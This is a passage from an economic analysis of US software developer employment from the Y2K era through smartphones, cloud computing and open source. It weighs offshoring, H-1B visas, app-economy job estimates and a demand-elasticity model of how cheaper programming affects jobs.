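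Unemployment rates are clearer evidence that developers suffered. According to Levine, the rate for computer programmers rose from 1.6 percent in 2000 to 6.4 percent in 2003, while the rate for all professional workers rose from 1.7 to 3.2 percent. By 2006 the rates had fallen to 2.4 percent for programmers and 2.1 percent for all professionals.

Average pay in computer systems design fell almost 5 percent between 2000 and 2002, but Sargent found that pay rose in every computer occupation, from 2.2 percent for programmers to 6.2 percent for managers. The most likely reason for the difference is that the employer survey leaves out bonuses, while the industry average for 2000 probably includes large gains from stock options. Consumer prices rose about 4.5 percent over those two years, so even by Sargent's figures programmers' real pay fell.

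### Year 2000 repairs and speculative money

Sargent attributed the fall in jobs to the collapse of internet companies, the end of Year 2000 repairs, the September 2001 attacks, cuts in corporate technology budgets, the recession, productivity and offshoring. Sargent did not try to divide the losses among these causes and called their separate effects uncertain. The dates of the internet collapse and the end of Year 2000 repairs allow a rough division between temporary and lasting demand.

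Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer would read 2000 as 1900. Companies had to repair or replace these programs before 2000, whatever developers charged. This was a temporary demand shift. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, said at the time that companies needed COBOL developers for a short while to fix Year 2000 problems, but would want developers who knew Java, a language popular for network applications, for the foreseeable future. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Slowdown in computer-services employment growth* (2002), also attributed the growth of the late 1990s to the internet and Year 2000 fears.

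Year 2000 repairs ended in early 2000, but computer systems design added 122,000 jobs that year, so other demand was growing fast enough to cover the loss. The repair work may still have deepened the later slump, because companies that replaced whole systems in 1998 and 1999 had no reason to replace them again in 2002.

Investors were the other temporary source of demand. They funded start-ups to build websites before the companies had any revenue, and the start-ups stopped hiring when share prices collapsed from March 2000. The Economic Policy Institute, quoted by Levine, wrote that speculation had partly inflated demand for IT workers from the mid-1990s until the recession.

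Most of the growth outlasted its two temporary causes, which suggests that much of the demand was lasting. In 2003, at the bottom of the slump, computer systems design still employed 78 percent more people than in 1995. The crash had removed a little under a quarter of the jobs added during the boom. Software investment at its low point in 2002 was 2.3 times its 1995 level. Some of the remaining jobs must still have depended on the boom, for instance at companies that survived on money they had already raised.

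### Was there a shortage of IT workers?

In the late 1990s, employers told Congress that they could not find enough people with information technology (IT) skills. Much of the debate was about the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire foreign professionals temporarily, often for computer work. Congress raised the annual limit on new visas from 65,000 to 115,000 for 1999 and 2000, and then to 195,000 for 2001 to 2003.

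Economists doubted the claim of a persistent shortage because pay should rise when employers compete for too few workers, drawing more people into the field. An economist writing on Econlib recalled objecting in December 1997, when the Commerce Department forecast such a shortage. By 2003, unemployment among developers seemed to support the objection. Pay did rise during the boom. In computer systems design it rose 20 percent between 1998 and 2000, while consumer prices rose less than 6 percent, although stock options probably account for some of the pay increase. Such raises are good evidence of a tight labor market, but they also end shortages by attracting more workers.

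H-1B visas may have held the raises down. In *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001), a study ordered by Congress, the National Research Council found that the H-1B workforce was large enough "to keep wages from rising as fast as might be expected", as quoted in eWeek's *Tech Worker Shortage, H-1B System Challenged*. Matloff's *On the Need for Reform of the H-1B Non-Immigrant Work Visa* (2003) argued that the data did not support the claims of a shortage and that employers mainly wanted "cheap, compliant labor". The Computing Research Association thought the data were too poor to settle the matter by region or occupation.

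Demand for visas followed the business cycle. According to Levine's dates, employers used up the 1999 allowance by June 1999 and the 2000 allowance by March 2000, but did not reach the higher limit in any year from 2001 to 2003. After the limit returned to 65,000, they used up the 2006 allowance before the fiscal year began. This suggests that employers were responding to real changes in their workload, but it does not show whether they could have found Americans at higher pay.

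H-1B visas matter to the question of programming jobs because lower pay makes software cheaper to produce, as better tools do. Visa holders worked in the United States, so official US employment figures included their jobs. Offshoring also lowered the cost of programming through lower pay, but it put the jobs in other countries.

### Yourdon's prediction and the move abroad

In *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1992), Edward Yourdon, a well-known writer on software methods, predicted that American developers would "share the fate of the dodo bird" by the end of the decade. According to *Rise & Resurrection of the American Programmer*, a Slashdot review by SEGV, his premise was that North American developers cost more, produced less and wrote worse software than developers elsewhere. He did not expect automatic programming or end users to be the cause.

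Instead, programmers became scarce in the late 1990s. An article named after Yourdon's *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, attributed part of the shortage to Year 2000 repairs but noted that demand stayed strong after they ended. Yourdon had already withdrawn his forecast in *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer* (1996), which described new work for developers on the internet and in Java. He later returned to foreign competition in *Outsource*, as Datamation reported. He had been right that programming would move abroad, but had underestimated how much new programming Americans would order in the meantime.

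India received much of the work. Companies such as Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro already had American clients, and Year 2000 repairs brought them many more, because the work was repetitive and easy to describe. Telephone companies laid a lot of undersea cable during the boom, which made it cheap for teams in Bangalore to work on computers in New Jersey. India's exports of software and related services, including call centres, grew from under $1 billion a year in the mid-1990s to more than $20 billion by 2006.

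The work American companies sent offshore was mostly writing and maintaining business applications. InformationWeek's *Offshore Outsourcers Said To Seek Risk Balance* reported in 2004 that this work accounted for much of the growth in offshoring, and that 63 percent of the 1,000 largest American companies still sent no work abroad.

### The forecasts of 2002–2004

The best-known forecast came from the research firm Forrester, which predicted that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015 and raised the figure to 3.4 million in 2004. Datamation's *Nearly 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore* reported that John McCarthy, the Forrester analyst responsible, expected the IT industry to lead the way. But most of the jobs in the forecast were in other fields. eWeek's *Offshore Outsourcing* put the number of computer jobs at about 473,000, equal to about a sixth of American computer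 employment in 2000.

The economist Alan Blinder's estimate, also widely quoted, was even larger, at about 29 million Americans in occupations that could in principle move abroad. The Congressional Research Service (2012) warned that such a count may overstate actual losses because it ignores other factors that employers consider. Some companies had brought work back because they disliked the quality or because foreign wages had risen.

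The consulting firm Global Insight, working for an IT trade association, projected more than 500,000 new IT jobs between 2003 and 2008, about half of them abroad. In *Fastest growing jobs, 2000-2010* (2001), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of applications software engineers to double in ten years. But its next projections, Sargent noted, almost halved the expected number of new computer jobs, from 2.15 million to 1.15 million.

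Offshoring was probably too small to explain most of the bust. Forrester estimated that 315,000 service jobs of all kinds had moved offshore by the end of 2003. If 14 percent of them were computer jobs, as in the long-term forecast, that is about 45,000, while computer systems design alone lost 174,000. The true share was probably higher, since computer jobs moved early, but it would have to be more than half to match the loss in that one industry.

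### How offshoring compares with a better tool

Offshoring is the era's closest thing to a test of cheaper programming, because it reduced the cost of writing a program without changing what the program could do. Suppose a program takes ten developer-years at $100,000 each, or $1 million. If the buyer sends six of those years to India at $30,000 each, including coordination, the program costs $580,000. A tool that let American developers finish the program in 5.8 developer-years would save the buyer the same amount.

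Each program still requires 5.8 American developers for a year with the tool, compared with four under offshoring. The table starts with 100 American developers, on the assumption that buyers receive the whole saving and pay does not change.

| Price elasticity of demand | American developers with the tool | American developers with offshoring | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 53 | 79 |
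| 1 | 100 | 69 | 103 |
| 2 | 172 | 119 | 178 |

With the tool, American employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1. With offshoring, the elasticity has to be above about 1.7, because buyers must order two and a half times as many programs to keep the same number of Americans employed. Offshoring raises the total number of developers in the two countries at any elasticity above zero, since each program takes as much labour as before. Foreign developers are a cheaper substitute for American ones, as AI is in the earlier theory.

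A tool can keep improving, but the saving from offshoring cannot exceed the wage gap, which narrows as companies compete for Indian staff. Offshoring is also limited to work that a buyer can describe to someone far away. According to eWeek, Matloff, a critic of H-1B visas, nonetheless argued that the United States would never offshore a substantial number of highly skilled jobs such as software engineering.

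### What happened to American developers and programmers

The employer surveys used the same categories in 2000 and 2006, so they avoid the break in the household figures. The 2000 numbers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the 2006 numbers from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2007).

| Occupation | Jobs, 2000 | Jobs, 2006 | Change in jobs | Change in mean pay |
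|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 530,730 | 396,020 | −25% | +14% |
| Software engineers, applications | 374,640 | 472,520 | +26% | +17% |
| Software engineers, systems software | 264,610 | 329,060 | +24% | +23% |
| All three | 1,169,980 | 1,197,600 | +2% | |

Consumer prices rose about 17 percent in the same period, so real pay fell for programmers, stayed level for applications engineers and rose for systems software engineers. The 2006 estimates combine survey responses from November 2003 onwards, so they may miss some of the recovery.

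Offshoring, new programming tools and changes in job titles would each make programmer jobs fall and software engineer jobs rise, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. Programmers work from written specifications, which are easy to send abroad, whereas software engineers need more contact with users. Tools such as scripting languages reduce coding more than design. Employers could also have moved programmers into engineering titles without changing their work.

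The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected programmer jobs in computer systems design to grow more slowly than other computer jobs because companies would increasingly send them to cheaper countries (Csorny, 2013, *Careers in the growing field of information technology services*). Yet employment in computer systems design recovered while offshoring was expanding, growing 22 percent between 2003 and 2007, to 1,377,000. Cheaper foreign labour therefore did not prevent growth at home, although employment might have grown faster without it.

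### Cheaper software or a bigger internet

The recovery is weak evidence that cheaper programming created the jobs. The official price of software, which is spending divided by the official quantity, can be used to calculate how strongly buyers would have had to respond if only the price had changed. That price depends partly on developers' wages and may understate how fast software became cheaper, so the last column repeats the calculation with a price that falls 10 percent a year.

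| Period | Official price | Official quantity | Implied elasticity | Implied elasticity if price fell 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | −8% | +160% | 11 | 2.7 |
| 2000–2002 | −3% | +1% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2002–2006 | −10% | +38% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

An elasticity of 11 is far above anything Bessen estimated, even for early cars. Each of the lower figures in the last column is believable on its own, but the response to price is unlikely to have fallen by two thirds in 2000 and then recovered. Something other than price must have moved demand in at least some of these years. Speculative money and Year 2000 work explain the early rise and the sudden stop, but they cannot explain the recovery because both were gone by 2002.

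Only a few percent of American adults had broadband at home in 2000, but about two fifths did by 2006. Developers could then build maps, video sites and business programs that ran in a browser, all of which had been very slow over a telephone line. Online advertising revenue also grew, from about $6 billion in 2002 to about $17 billion in 2006. It paid developers to write search engines and social networks that were free to use, so these companies' revenue depended on the size of their audience rather than on any fall in the price of software.

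## Smartphones, cloud computing and open source, 2007–2021

Before 2008, a developer who wanted to sell a mobile phone program usually needed a deal with a phone maker or network operator, because those companies decided what their customers could install. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, a year after the first iPhone, with 500 apps, according to Apple's *The App Store turns 10* (2018). Google opened a store for Android phones a few months later. In the same years, companies began to rent computers over the internet, and developers built more of their programs out of free code. All of this made software cheaper to release. But hundreds of millions of people were also buying smartphones, so the effect of cheaper production is as hard to separate from the effect of a new kind of computer as it was in the PC era.

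### Releasing an app

Publishing an app requires a developer account, which costs $99 a year from Apple and $25 once from Google, as Kollnig and Binns note in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022). The developer downloads a free toolkit with ready-made code for buttons, maps and the camera, writes the app on an ordinary computer, tests it on a phone and uploads it. Apple's staff review each app, while Google traditionally relied mostly on software for this. The store then lists the app, delivers it, collects the money and distributes updates. For most of the period, Apple and Google kept 30 percent of sales.

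A 99-cent app therefore earned its developer about 69 cents a copy, so an app that cost $50,000 to write needed about 72,000 buyers to break even. Few small companies could have found that many customers for a phone program on their own.

Phones also created work that had not existed before. An iPhone app does not run on Android, so a bank that already had a website might now need two more versions of the same service. Ariel (2018), in *iOS Developers Ship 29% Fewer Apps In 2017, The First Ever Decline*, counted about 450,000 apps available for both systems, or 8.5 percent of the total. Some tools let developers write an app once for both systems, but few new apps were made with them, and the number fell between 2016 and 2017. Companies that wanted to reach every customer mostly paid for the extra versions because their customers had changed devices.

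### Renting computers

An app that shares photos or takes orders also needs a program running on a server. Until the mid-2000s a developer had to guess how many users would come, buy enough machines for the busiest day, and install and maintain them. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computers, at first for 10 cents an hour. A developer could start a server in minutes and stop paying for it just as quickly.

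Suppose a start-up normally needs two servers, but needs 20 for ten days a year. Buying 20 at $3,000 each costs $60,000 before anyone has used the product. Renting two all year and another 18 for the ten days costs about $2,200 at Amazon's first price, and if the product fails after three months, the start-up has spent about $440. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because Amazon's early machines were not very powerful and it charged extra for storage and traffic. Still, renting greatly reduced the cost of a failed attempt. The next section describes a study that used Amazon's launch to estimate the effect on new companies.

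Amazon's revenue from cloud computing rose from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $62 billion in 2021, and Microsoft and Google built large competing services. Customers would otherwise have spent part of this money on their own machines, so the revenue does not measure how much labour they saved.

Cloud companies took over much of the work of installing and repairing servers, and specialist services took over some programming. O'Reilly's example is payment services such as Stripe, which let a developer who knows little about banking accept cards, a project that used to be difficult and risky. O'Reilly argues that companies still needed more developers, because a team that runs an online service keeps changing it, whereas publishers updated boxed programs every couple of years. This is a plausible explanation of why each product took more work, but it would hold even if programming had not become cheaper.

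### Reusing free code

A developer who needs to resize photos or encrypt messages can usually find an open-source package, install it with one command and call it from the program. Programmers reused code long before smartphones, but GitHub (2008) and npm (2010), a registry of JavaScript packages, made packages far easier to find and update.

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated in *The Value of Open Source Software* what companies would have to spend without it. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, but the packages are worth $8.8 trillion to their users (quoted in Willison, 2024). The larger figure is the cost if every company had to write its own version of each package it uses (The Decoder). The economists measured use by combining a census of the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs on companies' websites. They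 concluded that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more on software than they do if open source didn't exist. The Decoder puts worldwide software spending in 2020 at about $3.4 trillion.

The two values differ by a factor of about 2,100, which is roughly the number of companies that share a typical package. At $100,000 per developer-year, $8.8 trillion would pay for 88 million years of work, probably about three times what all the world's developers do in a year. Companies could never have done that much work, so the $8.8 trillion does not measure jobs that open source destroyed. Without free packages, they would have bought most of this code from suppliers or managed without it.

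The estimate is uncertain. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, and heise online's *Harvard study* reports that packages in one language, Go, account for more than $5 trillion. Chad Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry, called the paper "fundamentally flawed" and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it (Whitacre, 2024, *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*).

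The smaller figure is a better guide to the jobs at stake. If ten rival suppliers had each written every package without open source, the work would have cost $41.5 billion and taken about 415,000 developer-years, or about 20,000 jobs over twenty years. Maintaining and selling ten versions would have added more jobs, but the total would still be small compared with the more than two million Americans who write software. The main reason reuse did not visibly reduce hiring is probably that most of the duplicate work it avoided would never have been done.

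Free packages also leave developers with a lot of work. The packages cover needs that thousands of companies share, while a developer at an airline or a hospital spends much of the day on rules specific to that employer. Developers also have to keep the packages they use up to date. In December 2021, after researchers found a serious security flaw in Log4j, a free package that records what a program does, companies around the world had to search their systems for vulnerable copies and replace them. Reuse may still have eliminated jobs at companies that sold databases or web-server software, since free products competed directly with theirs. The official statistics cannot show how many people those companies would otherwise have hired.

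### A crowded market for apps

By September 2012 Apple's store had 700,000 apps and Google's had 675,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Ariel counted about 2.1 million in Apple's store and 3.6 million in Google's at the end of 2017. Developers released more than 1.5 million new Android apps that year, including some that stayed in the store for only a day.

App prices fell as the number of apps grew. The analytics firm Flurry found that 80 percent of iPhone apps were free in 2011 and 90 percent in 2013, when the average price was 19 cents (Engadget, 2013, *90% of iOS apps are free*). Advertisers paid for many of the free apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, put advertising at just over two thirds of app revenue from 2016 to 2019. Lower development costs cannot reduce the price of a free app, so they can only lead developers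 to release more apps or better ones.

Potharaju, Rahman and Carbunar (2018), in *A Longitudinal Study of Google Play*, followed 160,000 apps during 2012 and found no link between price changes and downloads. This is weak evidence that users ignored prices, because few apps changed their prices often and Google published downloads only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 5,000, which would hide a modest change in downloads.

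Most apps had few downloads. *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (2021) covers almost 1.9 million free apps, of which 64.6 percent had fewer than 5,000 downloads and 3.2 percent had a million or more. Even at 99 cents each, 5,000 downloads would have earned a developer less than $3,500. Potharaju and colleagues found that a small number of developers accounted for most downloads, and that developers who published many apps seldom published popular ones. Since advertisers pay for use, revenue was probably at least as concentrated as downloads.

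Counts of apps exaggerate the amount of paid work. Only 24 percent of the apps Potharaju and colleagues followed received an update within six months, and developers seemed to have abandoned many of the others. Potharaju and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a quarter of the apps on Google Play were clones.

Many developers kept entering the market despite the poor odds because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. In the model used by Janßen and colleagues, lower development costs therefore lead to more attempts, and some of the additional apps become hits.

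Janßen and colleagues tested this with a change that raised developers' costs, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The privacy law took effect in May 2018 and also restricted advertising. In their data on 4.1 million Android apps, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that developers had not simply dropped their worst ideas. Kollnig and Binns object that Google was removing old, cloned and low-quality apps at the time. The decline began almost two months before the law took effect, with 116,654 apps disappearing in one day, and Apple's store had no comparable drop.

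The objection is strong for the apps that disappeared. In a survey by Janßen and colleagues, only one in seven German app developers had removed an app because of the law, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of a third of the store. The objection is weaker for new apps, because one in eleven developers said they had decided against launching a finished app. But Google had also tightened its reviews and changed its search results. Higher costs probably reduced entry, so lower costs probably raise it, but by less than the headline figures imply. By March 2022 Google's store had about 2.6 million apps, 28 percent fewer than four years earlier (Hainzinger, 2022, *Fewer apps in Google Play Store than 4 years ago*).

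### How many jobs apps created

The best-known figures for jobs come from the economist Michael Mandel. His first study, sponsored by TechNet, a lobbying group of technology executives, found 466,000 "app economy" jobs in the United States, up from none in 2007 (TechNet, 2012). The estimates below up to 2016 come from his *U.S. App Economy Update* (2017), and the last two come from Mandel and Shapiro's *U.S. App Economy Update, 2022*.

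| Date | Estimated jobs | Growth per year since the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2011 | 466,000 | |
| April 2012 | 519,000 | 24% |
| June 2013 | 752,000 | 37% |
| December 2015 | 1,660,000 | 37% |
| December 2016 | 1,729,000 | 4% |
| April 2019 | 2,246,000 | 12% |
| January 2022 | 2,564,000 | 5% |

Mandel starts from online job advertisements that contain words such as "iOS", "Android" or "app". He reads a sample to remove false matches, such as an advertisement for a truck driver who will use an app. Because employers in 2015 were advertising about one technology job for every nine that existed, he multiplies the number of remaining advertisements by about nine. This gives his estimate of "core" jobs, which include app developers, security engineers and help-desk staff who support apps. He then adds support staff at the same companies, such as accountants and salespeople, and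 "spillover" jobs elsewhere, such as those of restaurant workers and bank tellers.

Core jobs are a minority of the 1.729 million jobs in the 2017 report, but its main text and appendix imply different counts. The main text assumes one support job and one spillover job for each core job, which makes 576,000 jobs core. The appendix assumes one spillover job for every job at the company, including support jobs, which makes 432,000 core. The 2012 study assumed half a spillover job per company job, according to eWeek's *iOS, Android App Economy Fuel 500K U.S. Jobs*, the same ratio as in the main text. If Mandel used the appendix's rule in 2016, some of the estimated growth since 2011 comes from the change of multiplier.

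The growth between the 2013 and 2015 estimates is also uncertain, because Mandel switched to a different database of advertisements and shortened the list of search terms. In the next year, when he measured growth within one database, the number of jobs rose only 4 percent. The multiplier of nine may be too high as well, because a fast-growing field usually has more vacancies for each existing job. If app employers were advertising one vacancy for every six existing jobs, the estimate would be 50 percent too large. An advertisement that asks for some knowledge of Android also counts as a whole app job, even if the developer will spend most of the week on a website.

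Even an accurate count would not show how many of these people would have been out of work without smartphones. Apple claimed in 2012 to have created or supported 514,000 American jobs, including 210,000 that it estimated with Mandel's method. MacDailyNews (2012) quotes the economist David Autor's view that most of the workers Apple counted would otherwise have found jobs elsewhere. Developers in particular had good alternatives, since American companies were hiring them for many other purposes. A retailer with a fixed technology budget might also have moved its developers from the website to the app without hiring anyone.

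The number of spillover jobs depends on the state of the economy. In 2011, when about 9 percent of American workers were unemployed, a developer's spending at restaurants may well have put somebody back to work. By 2019 unemployment was below 4 percent, and a restaurant would more likely have hired someone who already had a job.

Mandel and Shapiro credit the app economy with about 20 percent of American job growth between July 2008 and early 2022. They divide its 2.564 million jobs by the 13 million that the whole economy added. But the 13 million is net of job losses in other industries, while the app figure leaves out any jobs that apps eliminated. Mandel wrote in his 2017 report that banks used apps to draw customers away from expensive branches. Core jobs are a third of the app total, and counting only those would put the share under 7 percent.

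Other organisations published their own counts, including a University of Maryland estimate that Facebook apps supported between 129,000 and 182,000 jobs. Mandel warned against adding such figures together, because the same person may write an Apple app one day and an Android app the next (Progressive Policy Institute, 2012, *As Boom Lures App Creators, Tough Part Is Making a Living*).

### The hiring surge of 2020–2022

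When the pandemic closed offices and shops in March 2020, companies moved work and sales online within weeks. Mandel and Shapiro describe restaurants that came to depend on delivery orders, clinics that began seeing patients by video and banks that merged branches. But their estimate of app jobs rose only 6 percent between February 2020 and January 2022, so phone apps can explain only a small part of the surge that followed.

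Hiring was much stronger elsewhere. Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022. Employment at American software publishers rose 29 percent between 2020 and 2023, according to the official index described earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew from about 119,000 employees of all kinds at the end of 2019 to 190,000 three years later, and Facebook's owner, Meta, grew from 45,000 to 86,000. When Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that he had wrongly expected the jump in online business to last.

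Low interest rates contributed as well. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero in March 2020 and kept it there for two years. Low rates encourage software hiring because a company pays its developers now and earns the revenue later. Suppose a product costs $1 million to write and will bring in $1.5 million after eight years. At an interest rate of 2 percent, that revenue is worth $1.28 million today, so the company hires the developers. At 7 percent it is worth $870,000, so the company drops the project, even though programming costs and customer demand are the same. Investors also put more than $300 billion into American start-ups in 2021, about twice as much as in 2020.

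Both causes were partly temporary shifts in demand. Cheaper programming could not have contributed much to the surge, because AI coding assistants were only beginning to appear in 2021 and other tools were improving no faster than before.

Because of the surge, later comparisons depend heavily on the starting year. In the 2023 forecast *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, Mann estimates that American computer jobs grow by about 2.6 percent a year in the long run. A company that had 100 developers at the end of 2019 and grew at that rate would have 108 at the end of 2022 and 120 at the end of 2026. If it hired ahead of the trend and already had 120 at the end of 2022, it could add no one for four years and still end up on its old path. Its growth would be zero if measured from 2022, but would match the long-run rate if measured from 2019. The fall in vacancies after 2022 started from the peak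 of this surge.

### After most people had a smartphone

The spread of smartphones followed an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few people remained without one. Economists often describe such a curve with the formula

share of people who own one = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the final share, r is the speed of adoption, t is the year and m is the year in which ownership reaches half of K. The number of new owners per year peaks in year m and then falls towards zero. About 35 percent of American adults had a smartphone in 2011, 77 percent in 2016 and 85 percent in 2021, so ownership rose 42 percentage points in the first five years and 8 in the next five.

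This matters for jobs because building an app takes more work than maintaining it for a year. Suppose each of 1,000 companies commissions an app once enough of its customers have smartphones. An app takes four developer-years to build and one developer-year annually to maintain.

| Year | Companies commissioning an app | Developers building | Developers maintaining | Total developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
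| 1 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 150 | 600 | 50 | 650 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 150 | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 50 | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Employment falls 41 percent from its peak, even though every company keeps its app and the tools never change. Some of the hiring in the smartphone era was a one-off expansion of this kind, which could not continue at the same pace once customers had smartphones.

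Demand kept growing from 2016 to 2019, even though most Americans already had smartphones, the pandemic had not begun, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates for most of the period. Mandel's estimate of app jobs grew 12 percent a year from the end of 2016 to April 2019, though that estimate may not be reliable. According to figures in Janßen and colleagues, users' payments to the app stores and mobile advertising together rose from $124 billion in 2016 to $273 billion in 2019. Some of the increase came from new smartphone owners in other countries, as the number of Android users worldwide rose from 2 billion in May 2017 to 2.5 billion two years later. But revenue grew much faster, so companies were also earning more per user.

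Most of that money came from advertisers following their audiences from television, newspapers and desktop websites to the phone, so lower app prices cannot explain it. Rented servers and free code probably let companies develop more software with the money they received. It is hard to say how much more, because nearly every developer gained access to both at about the same time, leaving few without them for comparison.

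## Separating one technology wave from the next

Programming became cheaper in the PC, internet and smartphone eras, and each era also brought devices or networks that needed software. The extended form of Bessen's model combines the two causes. With a for the yearly growth in output per developer, ε for the price elasticity of demand and g for the demand shift,

employment growth = (ε − 1) × a + g.

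Official statistics supply employment growth and a, however roughly. Nobody observes ε or g, so each era gives one equation with two unknowns.

### What the growth figures allow

Adding a to both sides turns employment growth into output growth, and rearranging gives

ε = (output growth − g) ÷ a.

Bessen estimates from official statistics that American software output grew 9.3 percent a year and output per developer grew 3.9 percent. If nothing else raised demand, the elasticity of demand was 9.3 ÷ 3.9, or about 2.4, and better tools created all the new jobs. If new platforms and rising incomes added 6 percentage points a year to output growth, the elasticity was 3.3 ÷ 3.9, or about 0.85, and better tools on their own reduced employment slightly. Every row of the table below is consistent with these growth rates.

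| Demand shift, points a year | Elasticity | Employment growth if the shift stops | Employment growth if the shift continues and productivity growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.38 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 1.87 | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 1.36 | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| 5.4 | 1.00 | 0% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 0.85 | −0.6% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 0.33 | −2.6% | 2.8% |

If the shift stopped just as productivity growth doubled, employment would grow 10.8 percent a year in the top row and shrink 5.2 percent a year in the bottom row.

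The break-even shift of 5.4 points equals the growth rate of employment, so it depends on the headcount but not on the price index. With computer programmers included, employment grew only about 3.2 percent a year, and a shift of 3.2 points would bring the elasticity down to 1. American incomes grew a little over 2 percent a year after inflation in this period. If spending on software rises in step with income, new platforms would have had to add only about one more point to reach 3.2.

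Looking at several eras does not solve the problem, because each era adds a new shift as well as an equation. Even if the elasticity never changed, there would be one more unknown than equations. Comparing periods of fast and slow productivity growth works only if the shift was no larger in the fast periods. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.8. In a slow decade, productivity grows 2 percent a year and the shift adds 2 points, so output grows 3.6 percent. In a fast decade, productivity grows 5 percent a year and the shift adds 6 points, so output grows 10 percent. Output growth is 6.4 points higher for 3 extra points of productivity growth, which looks like an elasticity of 2.1. New platforms make this mistake likely because they tend to bring new tools and new customers at the same time, as the iPhone did with its free toolkit and its store.

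The equation also assumes that prices fall as fast as productivity rises. If sellers keep part of the saving, the share they pass on becomes a third unknown.

### Five waves on one timeline

The table compares the main waves. The household figures come from Martin's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2021), and the smartphone figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) gives the start of cloud computing. The table includes cheap money because low interest rates encourage companies to hire developers now for revenue later. The dates for cheap money come from FRED's *Interest Rates and Price Indexes; Effective Federal Funds Rate (Percent), Level*, the Chicago Fed's *The Federal Funds Rate* and a chart from the Federal Reserve.

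| Wave | Measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | US households with a computer | 8% in 1984 | 51% in 2000 | 75% in 2017 |
| Internet | US households using it | 18% in 1997 | 62% in 2007 | 78% in 2017 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon's rental business | First services in 2006 | $4.6 billion revenue in 2014 | $62 billion revenue in 2021 |
| Smartphone | US adults who own one | 35% in May 2011 | 56% in May 2013 | 91% in 2024 and in 2026 |
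| Cheap money | Federal Reserve's main interest rate | About 1% at the end of 2003 | Near zero, late 2008 to December 2015 | Near zero, early 2020 to early 2022 |

After the mid-1990s, the technology waves almost always overlapped. Households were still buying their first computers when they went online. The Federal Reserve's rate fell close to zero within months of the App Store's opening. While it stayed there, smartphone ownership nearly doubled, reaching 69 percent of adults in November 2015, and companies moved their programs onto rented servers. The decade from 1984 comes closest to a single wave, but personal computers were getting cheaper and better throughout it.

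The waves also overlap in the statistics. The Census Bureau's main survey counts smartphones as computers. By that definition, 92 percent of households had a computer in 2018, but only 78 percent had a desktop or laptop.

Each wave also helped cause the next. The web spread quickly because many homes already had a computer that could reach it. Amazon built its cloud services from software it had developed to run its own online shop, according to Ewens and colleagues. Smartphone apps kept their data on cloud servers. Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, stored its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015. Low interest rates made it easier for investors to fund companies like these while they had little revenue.

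When causes reinforce one another, there is no unique way to divide the result between them. Suppose a country would have 100 developers with neither smartphones nor cloud computing, 120 with smartphones alone, 130 with cloud computing alone and 200 with both. Smartphones add 20 jobs without cloud computing and 70 with it. Any estimate of the jobs created by smartphones therefore depends on what the counterfactual assumes about everything else.

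### General-purpose technologies

Economists call inventions of this kind general-purpose technologies. *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) uses Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 definition, under which a general-purpose technology is widely used, keeps improving, and enables the industries that use it to invent things of their own. Steam power, the mainframe and the personal computer are examples. Faster machines make it more worthwhile to invent applications, which in turn make it more worthwhile to build faster machines. Much of what other industries invent using computers is software, so developers' jobs depend on progress in the machines as well as in their own tools.

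Bresnahan and Yin also describe how one platform leads to another. IBM's mainframes automated the paperwork of large organisations, and once customers had built their systems around them, no rival could take that market directly. Makers of minicomputers and workstations instead sold to people the mainframe did not suit, improved their machines, and later competed for IBM's own customers. In 2010, Bresnahan and Yin saw signs that consumer devices might do the same to the Windows PC. On this account, a wave begins as a shift in demand, with new customers and new uses, and the response to lower prices matters more later, when the old customers get a cheaper way to do what they already did.

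Cheaper machines raise the demand for programs because customers pay for both, as in the earlier example of a computer centre. Suppose programs make up a share s of the joint cost, and purchases of the pair rise by η percent when that cost falls by 1 percent. If programs get 1 percent cheaper, software demand rises by s × η percent. If machines get 1 percent cheaper, it rises by (1 − s) × η percent, and that increase is part of the demand shift.

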